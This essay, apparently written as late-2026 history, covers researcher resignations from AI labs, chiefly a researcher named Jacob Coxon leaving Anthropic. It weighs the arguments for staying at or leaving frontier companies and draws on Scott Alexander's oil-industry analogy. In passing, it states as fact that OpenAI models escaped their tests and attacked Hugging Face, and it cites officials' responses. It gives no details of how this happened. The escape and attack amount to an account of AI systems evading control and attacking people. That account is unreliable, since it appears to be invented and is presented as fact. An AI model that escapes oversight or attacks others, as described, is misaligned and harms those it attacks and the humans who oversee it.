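President Trump came closest to a reply the day after publication, though he was answering a reporter's question about OpenAI's escaped models, not the statement itself. He said "We're looking at controls," but he did not want restrictions that would leave America second to China, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*. On 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss a finished framework for testing frontier models, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The framework was voluntary and concerned cybersecurity. Officials could learn from such tests that a model was dangerous, but the tests would not slow anyone down, and Trump's remark about China suggests that he would have been wary of a tool that did.

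Other politicians asked for more than the signatories had. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and told them to pause development, as their companies had once promised in three safety policies. On 3 September five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on the laboratories themselves to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to move faster than governments could.

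Three days later Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went beyond what he had signed in July. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes a post in which he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He wrote this even as his own company was accelerating. OpenAI published an account that same weekend of how AI was speeding up its research, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). On the Monday Jacob Coxon, who had also signed in July, announced that he was leaving Anthropic.

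## Resignations in 2026 and the argument over staying

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention than any earlier one, was a capabilities researcher. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that he announced his departure on X on Tuesday 8 September and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. (Nolan dates the announcement to the Monday.)

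Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", but he gave a different explanation for each. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. On this account, hiring more people who fear AI would not slow Anthropic down, because fear of what others would do with AI gives them a reason to race. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously.

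Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, though other accounts give a shorter time. He left two months before his first shares would have vested, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, the other company he criticised. He also complained of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh wrote much the same after nearly two years at Anthropic, so Coxon's short stay is less of a reason to doubt him on this point.

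*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon was leaving the industry, whereas several of the senior people who left OpenAI had joined or founded other AI companies. Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement on pace between American companies more achievable, but that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He asked the researchers he left behind to "call for different conditions", but did not ask them to resign.

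### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

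Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, posted a longer statement in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to the statement, they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible companies. Marks added that researchers can nudge a model towards better behaviour but can't reliably align it, and that the plan, to the extent there is one, is to make models good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

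Hubinger and Marks both confirmed what Coxon had said about people's fears, but they did not endorse everything else Coxon said. Coxon said Anthropic was not acting responsibly, while Hubinger defended its efforts. Marks said he stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely. Their choices to leave or stay were the reverse of what one would expect if safety and capabilities researchers were opposed camps, since the person who quit over the danger had been making models more capable, and the two who agreed about the danger but stayed were safety researchers.

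Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei had written in an essay on 12 September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement had changed nothing. That was a fair description in September, but Anthropic has since let METR's staff in and delayed a training run, though it would be a stretch to credit Coxon with either.

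By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had reached about 6 million, according to paddo, who attributes the difference to insiders confirming what Coxon said. Their confirmation surely helped, but the *Wall Street Journal* had also published an exclusive with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and the public had just spent a summer reading about models breaking out of their tests.

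An earlier resignation from Anthropic shows how easily people can read too much into these letters. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, left in February 2026. He wrote of pressures "to set aside what matters most", and of a world in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns* quotes this passage but presents the letter as a complaint that the company set safety aside to stay competitive, which is a much more specific claim.

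Insiders can also be sincere but wrong. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have failed and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate, not a measurement. But we only need to know that safety and capabilities researchers mean what they say to judge whether they share a fear. Coxon gave up shares, which is decent evidence that he meant what he said. The fear already extended beyond safety teams in 2022. Nolan reports that in a survey of machine-learning researchers that year by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced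 AI.

### Two moves to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR about ten days before Coxon resigned. Josh Engels also joined METR, from a safety post at Google. METR examines frontier companies' models from outside, so neither move fits the choice people usually describe, between working for a frontier company and having no access to its models.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes all frontier companies to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton doesn't single out Anthropic, and thinks the company was partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Benton thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace "could be a win" compared with the much faster pace the companies are aiming for.

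Benton chose METR in the belief that engineers could build the technical means of restraining AI development, but that governments won't be willing to use them while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. So outsiders need reports of accidents and near-misses, figures on how fast capabilities are growing, and independent checks on whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks. METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic show how much such checks can tell the public and how much a company can still redact.

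Benton knows from the inside where a safety case is likely to be weak, which should make METR's reviews better. But an evaluator that hires from the companies it evaluates also takes on staff who have friends there and possibly own shares. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not own its stock will matter more if others follow Benton.

Benton also said that many of the colleagues who stayed were "terrified" by the systems they were building. They felt that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they went on. Hubinger had been Benton's manager and had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it.

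### The decisions nobody announces

Resignations make news, but hardly anyone announces a decision to stay. Suppose 400 safety researchers work at frontier companies and ten of them resign in protest in one year. Newspapers would print ten stories about conflict, but readers couldn't tell from the resignation letters whether the other 390 were content, needed the salary, or were losing the same argument with their managers every week.

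Public resignations can also understate discontent, because some people leave quietly for the same reasons that others leave loudly, and many who stay are unhappy. The 1,300 or so employees who signed the July statement far outnumber those who have resigned in public. Coxon told *TIME*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who remained, who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own work as safely as they could. Marks, who stayed, describes hope instead, and both may be right about the people they know.

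Showing that safety researchers are unusually likely to leave would require comparing their departure rate with that of capabilities researchers. Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures from OpenAI by August 2024 sounds high, but staff turnover there has reportedly been above average in general, and no one has published the figure for capabilities researchers. The resignations are better evidence of why particular people left than of how the two groups differ.

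### The case for leaving

Bengio's October appeal is gentler than its title. He did not condemn those who stay, and he granted that they have far more information and resources than the public to change things. He asked them to consider whether they were reassuring themselves as he once had. For years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, because he loved his work and could not face the possibility that it did harm.

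His appeal depends first on the claim that the companies' safety efforts are not "sufficiently slowing a dangerous race". The evidence mostly supports him. OpenAI's cancelled release and Anthropic's delayed training run show that safety concerns slow some things down, but not by much compared with the acceleration that METR estimated. The evidence can't show how fast the companies would have gone if nobody inside had objected.

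He also has to assume that the people who leave would do more good elsewhere. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, in 2025. He wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that it lacked time and people. So people who leave have places to go, and most technical safety researchers probably work outside the frontier companies already. It is unclear whether LawZero's approach will succeed. Bengio is also recruiting for his own organisation, though he is open about it.

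Remmelt Ellen made a harsher case in early 2024. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that a serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. The argument depends on people choosing an employer for its safety reputation, and the evidence that they do has since become rather good. Coxon chose an employer for this reason. Leike called OpenAI's promise of computing power an effective way of keeping staff. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on the same effect, though Amodei disagrees with Ellen about whether it is a good thing.

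Ellen also worried that managers can assign safety researchers to work they never signed up for, and that working long hours among people paid in the same way may weaken a researcher's ability to judge the company. For the first worry, Ellen had only a third-hand rumour that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, and admitted being unable to confirm it. The second now has better support, because Zarkesh has described this loss of judgement from experience. Hubinger and Marks are evidence against it, since they have kept their jobs and still say in public that their employer has no adequate plan. But someone who is frank about the danger can still be wrong about whether their own work reduces it.

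One of Ellen's reasons was the belief that general methods for keeping AI safe could never catch up while other engineers kept making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. This isn't an argument about employers, because if it is right, the same research would also fail at a university. Safety researchers should then give it up wherever they work and campaign against the companies instead.

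### The case for staying

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, replied to Ellen that a job at a frontier company, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. It kept listing such jobs, though it had removed one engineering post that Ellen complained about. Its guide urged readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

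People who defend staying usually argue first that researchers who stay keep their access to models and computing power, which for a long time only employees had. The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 weaken this argument but don't defeat it, because they are few and their access depends on the companies' continued agreement. Someone who wants to change how a model is trained, and not just examine it afterwards, still has to work at one of the companies.

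Safety staff who stay may also influence the company. One person who answered Ellen argued that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so a company in which some staff keep saying that AI could kill everyone will end up more careful than one in which nobody says it. Coxon's comparison fits this argument, since he found the stakes less well understood at OpenAI, which had lost about half of its long-term safety staff two years earlier, than at Anthropic. But the two companies may have differed all along, and Anthropic raced anyway, even though by his account nearly everyone there understood the danger. Shared belief seems to affect a company's concerns more reliably than its actions. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 is firmer evidence of influence, because safety staff had bad test results and the executives acted on them.

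The same person thought that safety-minded people might do even more good in capabilities jobs, because they would see more of what the company was building and their colleagues would find it harder to dismiss an engineer's worries than a safety researcher's. Two and a half years later, Coxon's case illustrated the second advantage. It also showed the drawback, since he had spent three years helping to build what he warned against.

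The most common argument for staying is that if a careful researcher turns down the job, the company will give it to someone less careful. This may well be true, but it is a good reason to stay only when good replacements are scarce. If the replacement would do 90 per cent as much good, the careful researcher adds only the remaining 10 per cent by staying, and could probably do more good somewhere else. If the replacement would do only 20 per cent as much, leaving is a serious loss. Good replacements are probably plentiful for junior research posts, since so many people are finishing safety fellowships, but they are much scarcer for production work and for a position like Hubinger's.

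Ellen answered that the argument covers only one decision at a time. A company that can easily replace one person would have more trouble replacing a whole community that has stopped applying, and the public would notice the refusal. She would rather see less talented people take the jobs than see respected organisations recommend working there.

The reaction to Coxon suggests what a public refusal can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the political response was faster and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier episodes. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, which he had begun drafting before Coxon resigned. None of this is law, and it did not result from one departure alone. Coxon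 could say that people inside were afraid because he no longer had a job to protect, but Hubinger, who still worked there, was able to confirm it. If every frightened researcher had already left, as Bengio would like, nobody inside could have confirmed what Coxon said.

### Opposing a company from the inside

Early in 2026, a writer on a forum for AI safety research set out a theory under which staying achieves almost nothing. The writer argued that safety teams, safety policies and good intentions do affect what a frontier company does, but that the company weakens or drops any of them that seriously threatens its power or its progress on capabilities. In this account, no one has to be lying, because most of the staff, and perhaps the leaders, sincerely find reasons why each decision was the responsible one. Those who can't find such reasons leave or lose their jobs.

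The writer cited OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment and the changes to Anthropic's safety framework as evidence, and asked whether any company had made a real sacrifice for safety in the past four years. The writer could think of only one candidate, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The writer promised to think better of Anthropic if it lost that business at great cost and still remained at the frontier. Something like this has happened. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic still has some of the best models in the world, though it is less clear how much the dispute cost the company.

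Anthropic's later six-week delay of a training run and OpenAI's cancelled release of an upgrade also count against the theory, at least the version in which safety always loses. These sacrifices were arguably small, but if the theory's defenders call any sacrifice a company survives small, no evidence could count against it.

Someone who evidently does alignment work at a frontier company replied that much of the theory was right, but that it left out employees who disagree with what the company does and don't invent a justification for it. The employee said this takes firm convictions, and that people who find themselves swayed by their colleagues' approval shouldn't work there. The same person had a lot of respect for capabilities researchers and felt similar to them in many ways, but disagreed strongly with them about what was good for the world. This is only one employee's account, but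 neither "at odds" nor "mostly colleagues" fully describes the relationship in it.

The reply also included a theory about what the two groups fight over. In this theory, capabilities researchers hate delays, mind giving up computing power much less, and mind a safety team working somewhere out of their way least of all. Say a company takes 100 days to produce its next model. If a safety review adds five days, the model is five days late and the time can't be made up. If the safety team takes 5 per cent of the processors instead, the capabilities researchers can drop their least promising experiments and may lose only a day or two. So a safety researcher who asks for processors can get a lot while slowing capabilities work very little.

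Another participant objected that if safety staff never delay a release, the company has bought good publicity for a small share of its budget. The participant added that when a safety team did have a claim on a large share, the company closed the team. The first person answered that a bargain can involve sacrifice on both sides and still leave both better off, and that OpenAI had hurt itself by breaking a promise.

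The record doesn't fit either of them very well. The Superalignment team's dispute with OpenAI was over computing power, which should have been easy to provide, but OpenAI refused. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the company accepted monitoring that used a good deal of extra computing power, delayed its own training and cancelled a release. I think it changed mostly because its models had attacked another company in between. What a safety team can get seems to depend on how frightened the executives are at least as much as on how much the company would have to give up.

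A researcher at one of the companies has explained that speaking to the media without permission is a much bigger offence than posting something provocative online, even if the post goes viral. Hubinger and Marks posted general remarks online, whereas the three people OpenAI dismissed in October had been accused of sharing confidential information with outsiders. An employee can apparently say that AI might kill everyone and keep the job, so long as the statement leaves out anything the company regards as secret, which is the information outsiders would need to check whether it is true.

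Before this, a sceptic on the same forum had doubted that it would matter if a few safety researchers spoke up, since Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had already said the same things and the chief executives had not. In September two of them spoke, and within five days Amodei agreed with Coxon on CNN.

### Oil companies and environmentalists

In 2022, Scott Alexander asked on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, why the AI safety movement was so friendly with the companies it worried about. He compared AI to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon did "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace did "fossil fuel safety", and everyone went to the same parties. The companies might answer that building AI and making it safe go together, like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. But many safety researchers thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody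 knew how to align it, and helping to build it looked like the opposite of that plan. Alexander suggested that perhaps they should at least "glare a little" at a friend who took a capabilities job.

Alexander nevertheless favoured co-operation, mainly because of the AI race. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most damage to those "most capable of feeling shame", which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and said he had made up the dates.

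The gaps in that example are four years long, and Alexander hoped that one careful team might get far enough ahead to study safety in its own time. That hasn't happened. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the careful companies of 2022 are mostly racing one another. A company that slowed down alone would therefore lose more than Alexander supposed, because a lead of a few months disappears quickly. But it is also less obvious that the result would be terrible, since the company that takes over might be OpenAI or Google rather than one that ignores safety. Unlike the campaign Alexander had in mind, the July signatories, Coxon and Benton all want several companies to slow down together, which would not hand the lead to any of them. China remains a difficulty, as he said it would be.

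Alexander also argued that the alliance benefited safety researchers, because the companies had funded their safety teams well and given them the latest models. The clearest evidence for this is Anthropic's recent transfer of staff to alignment work. However, OpenAI refused requests from its Superalignment team a year or two after he wrote, which is the clearest evidence against it. He also thought friendly companies might agree to stopgap measures or help draft regulation. They have done some of both, with exceptions of the kind seen in the history of Anthropic's pledge to halt.

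His remaining reason was that AI safety recruits from people who like doing AI research. If the movement declared war on the companies, those people might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. In 2026 heads of pretraining and chief scientists signed a call for the means to slow AI down, and a pretraining researcher wrote the year's most widely read attack on the race. So safety advocates can probably ask for a slowdown now without turning capabilities researchers against them. Friendliness toward the companies may never have been needed, or it may have worked, and people like Coxon may have come to share the fear because they had spent years among colleagues who talked about it. The summer's break-ins are a third possible explanation, and they happened too close in time to everything else for anyone to separate the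 three.

The comparison with oil fails here. If Marks is right, the people who run AI companies fear their product more than their junior staff do, and it would be hard to find an oil company where that is true. An environmentalist who joined Exxon would have to persuade management that there was a problem, but a safety researcher's managers at Anthropic already believe there is one and think it is a reason to stay ahead.

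Alexander has not changed sides. In July, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he applauded Amodei for signing the statement. He guessed that Amodei had either waited to avoid pressuring his employees or been left out by the organisers until the statement was published. In October he was still relying on careful companies to use a lead for alignment research. Anthropic's decision a month later to delay a training run is the best evidence so far that one of them might do so.
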